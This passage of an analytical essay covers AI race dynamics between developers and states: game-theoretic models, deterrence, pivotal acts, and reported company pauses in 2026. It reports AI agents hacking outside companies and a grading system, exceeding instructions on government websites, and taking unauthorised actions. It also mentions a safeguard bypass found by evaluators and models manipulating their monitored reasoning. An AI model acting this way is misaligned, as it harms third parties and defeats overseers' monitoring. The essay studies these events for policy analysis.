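Limits on hardware could also help the leader, though. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those depend on factories and on skills that nobody has written down. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which AI improves itself fully and only computing power limits the pace. The United States has far more computing power than China, so its lead would then grow even if both had the same model.

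Some people who expect an intelligence explosion don't expect the leader to stay in front. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarises a scenario he helped Kokotajlo's group write. In the scenario, AI sets off an explosion in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, but China steals the leading American model's weights and stays nearly level.

### Then what?

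Suppose the lead is real and lasts a year. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern challenges people who want to race China to say what they would do with it. He lists some possibilities:

- hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale;
- ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China;
- share or license the technology to buy China off;
- do nothing, and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until China catches up.

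He also asks who would carry out the plan, since the person planning it may not be in charge when the time comes. He expects governments to choose an easier stopgap instead.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how a leader might turn superintelligence into power, defines an actor as having a decisive advantage only if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. A weapon that kills most of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would not be willing to use it.

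**Sabotage** could turn a modest lead into a large one. If capability doubles every three months, a developer with a six-month lead is four times as capable as its rival. If hackers then halve the rival's pace for a year, the leader's capability doubles four times and the rival's doubles twice, which makes the leader 16 times as capable. But the rival returns to full speed when the hacking stops, so the leader has to continue indefinitely or use the larger lead for something else. The rival will also probably move its research onto isolated computers and may retaliate.

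Arbel and Tokson argue that there are only three ways to win a military AI race for good: conquering the rival, destroying its ability ever to do AI research and monitoring it afterward, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits. They want politicians who talk about winning to say so if they mean one of these. Anthropic and others who want only to stay ahead don't need any of the three, but they have to accept that the rival will keep trying to catch up.

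Bargaining is more attractive, and an agreement might even give its members a decisive advantage together. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a treaty that creates one international AI project and punishes countries that break away. But a rival that expects to catch up in six months has little reason to accept permanent limits now, unless it expects to lose a great deal in the meantime or fears the technology itself.

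A leader that buys off its rival by handing over the technology gives up its lead. It could instead offer income or cheap access to its models, but a government that fears domination by another country won't feel much safer after taking that country's money.

Gwern calls it unserious to reply, as some people would, that the leader could ask the AI for a better idea. If the only plans that would work are ones the leader refuses to carry out, he argues, cleverer advice won't help. He may be too sure that no other plan would work. Arbel and Tokson grant that a superintelligence might find solutions no human could think of. But a leader can't know beforehand that such a solution exists, and would have to trust the AI that proposed it.

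### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's pivotal act is an attempt to stop rivals with as little power as possible. The builder uses its AI for one limited task and leaves the larger questions for later, so it doesn't have to run the world or give the AI a complete set of human values. An AI should be easier to align for a narrow task than for an open-ended one.

The instruction to destroy every GPU is narrow, but carrying it out would mean attacking computers in most countries, and people could manufacture more. The AI would then have to keep stopping them, which would make it much like a singleton, or someone else would have to take over before the factories recovered.

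In 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected to laboratories planning such acts at all. He argued that a company that plans to shut down others' projects by force gives everyone else a reason to fear it, and makes cooperation on safety harder long before it can act. He also argued that even if the world needs some decisive change to prevent dangerous AI, it doesn't follow that one laboratory should impose it alone, although supporters often conflate the two claims. For example, a company could demonstrate the danger, and governments could then control the hardware.

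Critch's objection applies even if the act never happens, because the harm comes from planning it. Keeping the plan secret would avoid some of that harm, but the harm would be much worse if the plan were discovered. His alternative, however, depends on institutions acting in time, and Yudkowsky wanted a pivotal act because he didn't expect them to. In 2019, Kokotajlo suggested a middle option in which a project that had aligned its AI could decline to take over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. The member states would have to agree on the ban first, and China and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution.

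### Could superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

Any plan to force China to stop has to deal with its nuclear weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* breaks deterrence into conditions that an attacker could try to undermine. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to strike back, some of their weapons must survive, and the strike must do damage the attacker cares about. Killing the leaders, destroying every missile and submarine, or building a near-perfect missile defence would each remove one of these conditions.

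Any way of disabling a rival's nuclear weapons would be very hard to carry out reliably. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even with a 99.9% chance for each weapon, the chance of destroying them all is only about 82%. A single attack on the command system might disable them all at once, which is why people worry about hacking. But Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not on a network and would be difficult to disrupt this way.

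The political scientist Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he also argues that a brilliant design must go through procurement and production before it becomes a working weapon, which gives the rival time to see some of what is happening. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of.

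Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

This is a fair warning against certainty, but uncertainty helps deterrence. A government considering a first strike must be almost sure that it would succeed, and it has little reason to be sure of a weapon nobody has used in war. Fearon therefore doesn't have to prove that superintelligence would fail. However, an AI acting for itself might not care how many cities it lost, so deterrence gives less protection against loss of control than against a human winner.

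### The American monopoly of 1945–49

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This four-year lead, far longer than anyone now has in AI, is the nearest thing to a historical test of what a leader does.

In June 1946 the United States tried to bargain. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and it expected America's allies to outvote it in any such body. The plan failed, and both countries continued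 to work on nuclear weapons.

The United States didn't try conquest. Some senior officers and others argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could strike back, but according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* the idea never got further than a strategy exercise. The United States kept a large advantage in bombs and bombers into the 1950s, but President Eisenhower said "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets" and rejected such a war because of the number of people it would kill.

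The monopoly also gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour. It didn't prevent the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin in 1948 or building its own bomb. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked "then what?" as soon as they knew that Germany had no serious rival project, because building a bomb would make other countries want one.

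It is less clear whether the United States could have won. Members of the Extropians mailing list argued about this in 1997, when Mark Grant wrote that it could not have. In the discussion of Katja Grace's summary, one reader thought that a ruthless attack in the first year might have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. If that reply is right, the American lead was never decisive, and the case is little evidence of what a government would do with a decisive lead.

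Unlike the early atomic bomb, superintelligence could help invent better versions of itself and so widen its owner's lead. It might also offer ways to stop a rival without killing millions of people, and Eisenhower's objection would not apply to those. Still, the history of the bomb is a reason not to assume that a democracy with a temporary monopoly will find an acceptable way to make it permanent. The failure of one plan is also weak evidence against Anthropic's hope that China will negotiate most readily while the United States is far ahead.

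### A head start for defence

A leader that only wants to repair its defences before others get the same AI can avoid most of these problems. It doesn't have to defeat anyone's nuclear weapons, and its rivals may benefit from the repairs.

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *m* months. If attackers get the dangerous capability *t* months after the defenders, the share of systems still open to them is 2^(−*t*/*m*):

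| Time to fix half of what remains | Still open after a 1-month head start | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 79% | 25% |
| 12 months | 94% | 71% |

The speed of repairs can matter as much as the length of the lead. Six months is plenty of time to fix a browser that updates itself, but not long to fix old equipment in a hospital.

Anthropic gave selected partners a head start in April 2026 by releasing Claude Mythos Preview to them, and Firefox's record month of security fixes shows that this can be useful. But Anthropic could not control how long the head start would last. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 similar to Mythos, though slightly worse, at carrying out cyberattacks, and that it could complete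 a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

OpenAI relied on safeguards instead of restricting the whole model. GPT-5.5 was supposed to refuse dangerous requests except from users OpenAI had vetted. The institute's experts found a general way around the safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer also mentions a leak of Mythos that week, which it took as a sign that Anthropic's security was too weak for such a model.

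How much time the defenders had therefore depended on the attacker. An attacker who could defeat OpenAI's safeguards might have had a comparable tool within weeks. One who needed an open-weight model, which no company would be monitoring, probably had to wait longer, since those models have trailed in hacking by about six months. By November Anthropic was combining the two approaches. It sold Claude Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards, to everyone, and offered the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2 to cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that applied.

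A head start helps less against biological weapons, which Barnett and Scher think are much easier to make than to defend against. The leader would have to keep the capability from spreading for years while others built vaccine factories and stockpiles, and a six-month lead would run out long before they finished.

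## How competition affects the care taken

A lead can also give a developer time to make its own AI safe. Whether the developer uses the time that way depends partly on how close its rivals are and how much they mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, in which any team can go faster by taking less care.

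### How a race wears down safety

Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

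Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower therefore stays behind only as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

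If the leader's safety is above Δ / *e*, the follower has a reason to cut corners and overtake. The leader then has to cut back a little to stay in front, the follower cuts again, and so on until the leader's safety falls to Δ / *e*. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If Δ / *e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

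With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1, the chance is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would be better off if the leader took every precaution and the follower let it win. The leader's payoff would be 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower's 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then get more than 0.5 by winning with a safety level just under 0.8.

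### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare different kinds of race by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their work, interprets *µ* as the average difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. The risk is lower when *µ* is high, because skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners. No team takes any precautions when *µ* is close to zero.

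This table applies their formulas with *µ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. With *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

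One argument against founding a careful company to join the race is that an extra team can raise the risk. With *µ* = 1, an enmity of 1 and known capabilities, going from two teams to three raises it from 67% to 75%. Amodei hopes that a careful newcomer will make the others more careful, but the calculation doesn't account for this because it assumes all the teams have the same motives.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information adds to the danger. If nobody knows who is ahead, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), which gives complete safety in the first row of the table. By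 contrast, two teams that know they are nearly level also know that a small cut in safety would decide the race.

Newer work suggests that secrecy can also be dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that compete repeatedly can reward a rival for slowing down, but only if they can see that it has.

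### What a lead can pay for

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both argue that a large lead lets the leader slow down for safety, and the formula supports them, since the leader's safety rises with the gap. How much a lead of six months helps depends on how long safety takes. If complete safety takes a year longer than no precautions at all, six months is a gap of 0.5. If it takes five years longer, six months is only 0.1. The chance of disaster with a six-month lead is then:

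| Extra time that complete safety takes | Gap | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 years | 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. An American leader's safety is therefore limited by how much China fears an American success, not by how much Americans fear a Chinese one. If the United States doubled its gap from 0.2 to 0.4 by means that raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, its safety would stay at 0.4. Cutting off China's chips could widen the gap and raise enmity in this way, while a believable offer to share the benefits could lower enmity.

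How a team gets its lead also matters. In the model, each team's capability is fixed, so a team can't widen the gap Δ by hurrying. A real company could get ahead by skipping tests, but it would then have given up some of the safety that its lead was supposed to allow. Better security is a more promising way to widen the gap because it slows copying without making the leader less careful.

The formula also assumes that the leader spends its whole lead on safety, since winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A real leader may want to stay far ahead instead of using that time for safety. For example, Trump said in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

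### What the formula leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race in which nobody learns anything. Real developers release one AI model after another, see some of them misbehave, and can change course. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds. In its model, developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk alone, whereas a disaster in Armstrong's model harms everyone equally. In 2026, the way harm is shared falls between these two models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed another company, but OpenAI also had to stop some of its own work.

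The model also treats safety purely as a delay. A reader of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that AI systems need some kinds of safety to work at all in the real world. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, so competition rewards a company for preventing that, but it rewards the company less for preventing a rare disaster that customers can't observe beforehand. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, notes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that alignment and general progress have often come from the same research, as when human feedback made early AI assistants usable.

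Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams cannot make a binding agreement, although they suggest that building trust and merging projects might let teams escape the race to the bottom. They also assume that teams know how dangerous their systems are. A team that overestimates how safe its system is could cause a disaster even if it had no rivals.

Economists disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain developers racing to build powerful AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that they would race however terrible the catastrophe was. A catastrophe hurts a developer just as much when a rival causes it, so if a rival would run the same risk anyway, holding back doesn't make the developer any safer. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms don't race forever if the risk is high enough, probably because they can reduce the danger to themselves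 by slowing down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes competition between companies from two other causes of carelessness: companies care less about the distant future than about the present, and they don't bear all the harm a disaster would do to others. A monopolist would have both problems. But the paper also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) showing that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts those companies towards speed, which supports Armstrong's result about the number of teams.

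### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI held back parts of its development twice in 2026. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei writes that a swarm of agents in that attack targeted systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework had already committed it to pausing at that level.

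OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest AI models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which AI used tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored AI. Even a 20% increase in all of a company's computing would equal only about seven weeks of growth if that computing grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has. Competition may explain why OpenAI hadn't paid for the extra monitoring earlier, but a company without rivals might also have tried to save the money.

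OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after identifying the possible danger. On 25 September it again paused training of its latest AI models, hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions over the summer. One group of agents had found developer keys at the Department of Education, and another had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The evaluation group Transluce also reported that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and officials said that no private information had leaked.

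In November OpenAI said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It added that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Brockman, the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

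The simplest version of the race model does not easily explain these pauses. The formula predicts almost no safety when the gap between competitors is close to zero, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released similar AI models within weeks of each other, yet OpenAI still stopped. It may have cared less about losing than the model assumes, or expected Anthropic to hold back too. It also had selfish reasons to stop, because agents that probe government websites can lead to lawsuits and new laws.

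The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI took enough care. Both came after its agents had done something wrong, and the company has not published an estimate of how much ground the pauses lost it to competitors, though it has some interest in stressing that loss. Two weeks is also a small sacrifice compared with permanently giving up first place. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the first pause in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but said pacing should mean taking as long as a safety standard requires rather than waiting for a fixed time. In the same article, Andrew Freedman, of the safety group Fathom, said the effort looked genuine but market pressure would help determine how long it lasted.

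Pachocki gives more direct evidence of competition's effects. He writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also says that researchers collectively should probably not greatly accelerate such research. Armstrong and colleagues describe a very similar situation, in which each team makes a choice that it would like all of them to avoid.

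### Anthropic's delay

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its AI became more capable than the company could control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A LessWrong commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* interprets the new policy as requiring a delay when Anthropic has a lead. If that is right, the policy follows the same logic as the formula, requiring less caution when rivals are close.

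*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased AI models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statement, and the company may have been reluctant to look less safe than its rival.

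On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic moved the start of its next training run from November to January, at least six weeks later, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that he called this a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The company also postponed some releases and moved technical staff into safety and security, while smaller research projects continued.

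Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model is better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause in the middle of a scandal. But delaying was easier for Anthropic than it would be for most companies. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, and its stock market debut on 19 November had raised $81 billion, the most ever, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Six weeks is only about a quarter of the American lead over China, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it expected to fall behind.

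Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained AI model to help build a more powerful one, so that researchers can examine the new model first. For rules that would bind every company, Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Some of it may have other causes, since the 14-day wait is only a trial, but it is what one would expect from a company that thinks waiting alone would put it at a disadvantage.

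Competition may also affect what companies admit. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy and make it harder for rivals to collaborate on safety research. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test runs in July and reported three break-ins by Claude. Both companies faced the same market, so competition alone can't explain why one was more forthcoming.

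### The people who left

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He probably gave up a great deal of money, because he left before his stock options vested (Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*).

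That makes it easier to believe that Coxon was sincere, and he had seen both companies from the inside. But it doesn't show that the companies would have been more careful without each other. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he thinks the company is trying its best, and he stayed, so people who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether to help a careful competitor.

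Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) mentions two more researchers who spoke out that week, having recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also reports that Altman told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with other laboratories, though he had rejected a similar proposal in 2023. He had already been talking to the White House about the pace of AI development in July, so the resignations can't have started his change of mind, but they may have made the subject harder for him to ignore. If resignations damage a company's reputation or hiring, they give it more reason to be careful, but they also leave fewer worried people inside to object.

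### When precautions stop being enough

In Armstrong's model, a team becomes less safe only by choosing to take fewer precautions. But a company could also become less safe while keeping all its precautions, because those that work on weaker AI may fail on stronger AI. For example, OpenAI has checked whether alignment training worked mainly by monitoring the reasoning its models write out. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

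Racing would be dangerous even for a company that kept all its promises, unless its safeguards improved as quickly as its AI. Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Safeguards may be falling behind because companies are in a hurry, or because nobody yet knows how to build better ones, as Hubinger's remarks suggest. Weaker competition would help directly if haste is the main cause, but if the main cause is a lack of knowledge, slowing down helps only to the extent that researchers can use the extra time to learn what is missing.

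## Whether rivals can agree to hold back

If other laboratories, like Pachocki, believe they must pursue research that nobody should greatly accelerate, an agreement to hold back could leave them all better off. People who want to build first usually assume that no such agreement would work. Whether they are right depends largely on what each side would do if it were confident the other was holding back.

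### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The usual argument against an agreement treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. These are the payoffs from the earlier example, as one side sees them:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better in both columns, so a promise to hold back is worth little unless somebody can punish the side that breaks it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, for which they give these numbers:

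| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If two rival states each prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, racing is better for either one only if the other races. When both hold back, neither has a reason to change, and the same is true when both race. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence fits this case because a state that races alone still risks war, loss of control and a coup at home, which makes winning worth far less to it than mutual restraint.

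A state in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if it knew its rival had stopped, while a state in a trust dilemma would stop too. Suppose the rival races with probability *r*. On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10(1 − *r*) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − *r*) + *r*, so holding back is better as long as *r* is below 8/9. A state would need to be only about 11% sure of its rival's restraint, or 50% sure if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10. Katzke and Futerman therefore think even very imperfect inspections could make an agreement work.

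The choice of payoffs settles much of the dispute. A government that expects to control its superintelligence, and doesn't expect anyone to attack it first, will value winning alone above mutual restraint, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. Game theory can't establish whether those expectations are right.

Katzke and Futerman put little faith in promises. A government that breaks a public commitment loses some credibility, but no realistic penalty would matter more to it than survival. They rely instead on verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists they cite, think the need for verification is the main reason arms control is so rare, because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that help the other side in a war.

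Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones, and when neither the armed forces nor the economy depends on it much. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, and a state could keep these separate from the computers its military uses. They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use far less computing power.

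Their argument is harder to accept now than it was in 2024. AI companies do the research that might lead to superintelligence with models much like the ones they sell. An inspector would therefore have to find out what the chips in a data centre are computing, and that would reveal much more than counting them.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for self-interested states to prefer pausing. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner's AI escapes control, both states lose *C*. The chance of this catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

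Their other two variables determine who wins. The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead, and *σ* is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*))

Racing while the other pauses improves a state's chances. With *σ* at 0.1, a state that is level with its rival wins half the time if both pause, but 82% of the time if it alone races. Roussel and colleagues find that a state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

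*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *L* − 1

where *L* is its chance of losing when both make the same choice. For level states in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1), this comes to 1.6, so a catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Pausing while the rival races requires a *C* of 8.9. Between those values, the states are in a trust dilemma.

The paper divides the possible results into four "worlds", which it calls Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. Its formulas give these ranges of *C* for each when *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1:

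| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Preemption: both race | Subversion: only the follower races | Trust: both pause or both race | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

The Americans who told Qian that they would be more comfortable slowing down with a bigger lead were describing the leader's position in this table. Once *C* passes 1.4, a leader with an 88% chance will pause whatever the follower does. But the follower has only a 12% chance if both pause, and can raise it to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. At a *C* of 2, two evenly matched states could therefore both keep to a pause, but a state far behind would use the leader's pause to catch up.

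Even in the Trust world, a pause requires some confidence in the other side, and how much depends on *C*. If *C* is 2, a state level with its rival should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that the rival will too. If *C* is 4, 31% is enough. Reducing the winner's advantage, *W*, from 1 to 0.7 also helps, lowering the threshold for a mutual pause between level states from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 has about the same effect, because sprinting then has less effect on who wins.

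The model favors pausing by assuming that a state that pauses and then wins always builds a safe superintelligence. This requires researchers to solve alignment completely during the pause. If they learned little, the pause would only delay the catastrophe. The model also has no middle option of continuing more carefully, which Amodei wants, although Roussel and colleagues suggest adding one.

Governments act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe it would be severe. They cite the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that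 it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans wanted developers to wait until superintelligence was demonstrably safe and controllable.

This is good evidence that scientists and the American public are worried, but weaker evidence about the views of the people who would have to sign an agreement. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he sees a high *W*, but it doesn't suggest that he sees a high *C*. Two of the paper's authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the letter and the call for a ban.

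### Paying others to stay out

A leader can lower *W* by sharing what it gains, and this may also keep other countries from entering the race. Suppose a country would have to spend resources worth 0.1 to enter, and would then have a 30% chance of taking a prize worth 1 from the leader. On average, entering would gain the country 0.2 and lose the leader 0.3, so both are better off if the leader offers the country between 0.2 and 0.3 to stay out. They can both gain because the country no longer spends the 0.1 on entering. The deal is more attractive to both if a hurried rival might cause a catastrophe.

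If the leader shares new medicines or cheap access to a model, staying out of the race becomes more attractive to the other country. Sharing research methods does the same, but it also helps that country build its own system. If the methods raised its chance of winning to 60%, entering would be worth 0.5, and the leader would have to offer at least that much to keep it out.

Such offers have two other problems. Countries that never meant to compete could threaten to do so to get an offer. And a country that has given up its own project can do little if the leader later stops sharing, so it would want benefits that the leader can't easily take back.

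### What China appears to want

If the race is a trust dilemma, the United States should care a great deal about whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. People who think China is trying often cite Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues cite a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who uses Wu's plan to argue that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. But Wu runs a company, and American companies have announced similar ambitions without government direction.

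Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats, though they think some of the people involved believe what they say. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was beginning to talk about superintelligence, so the evidence is mixed.

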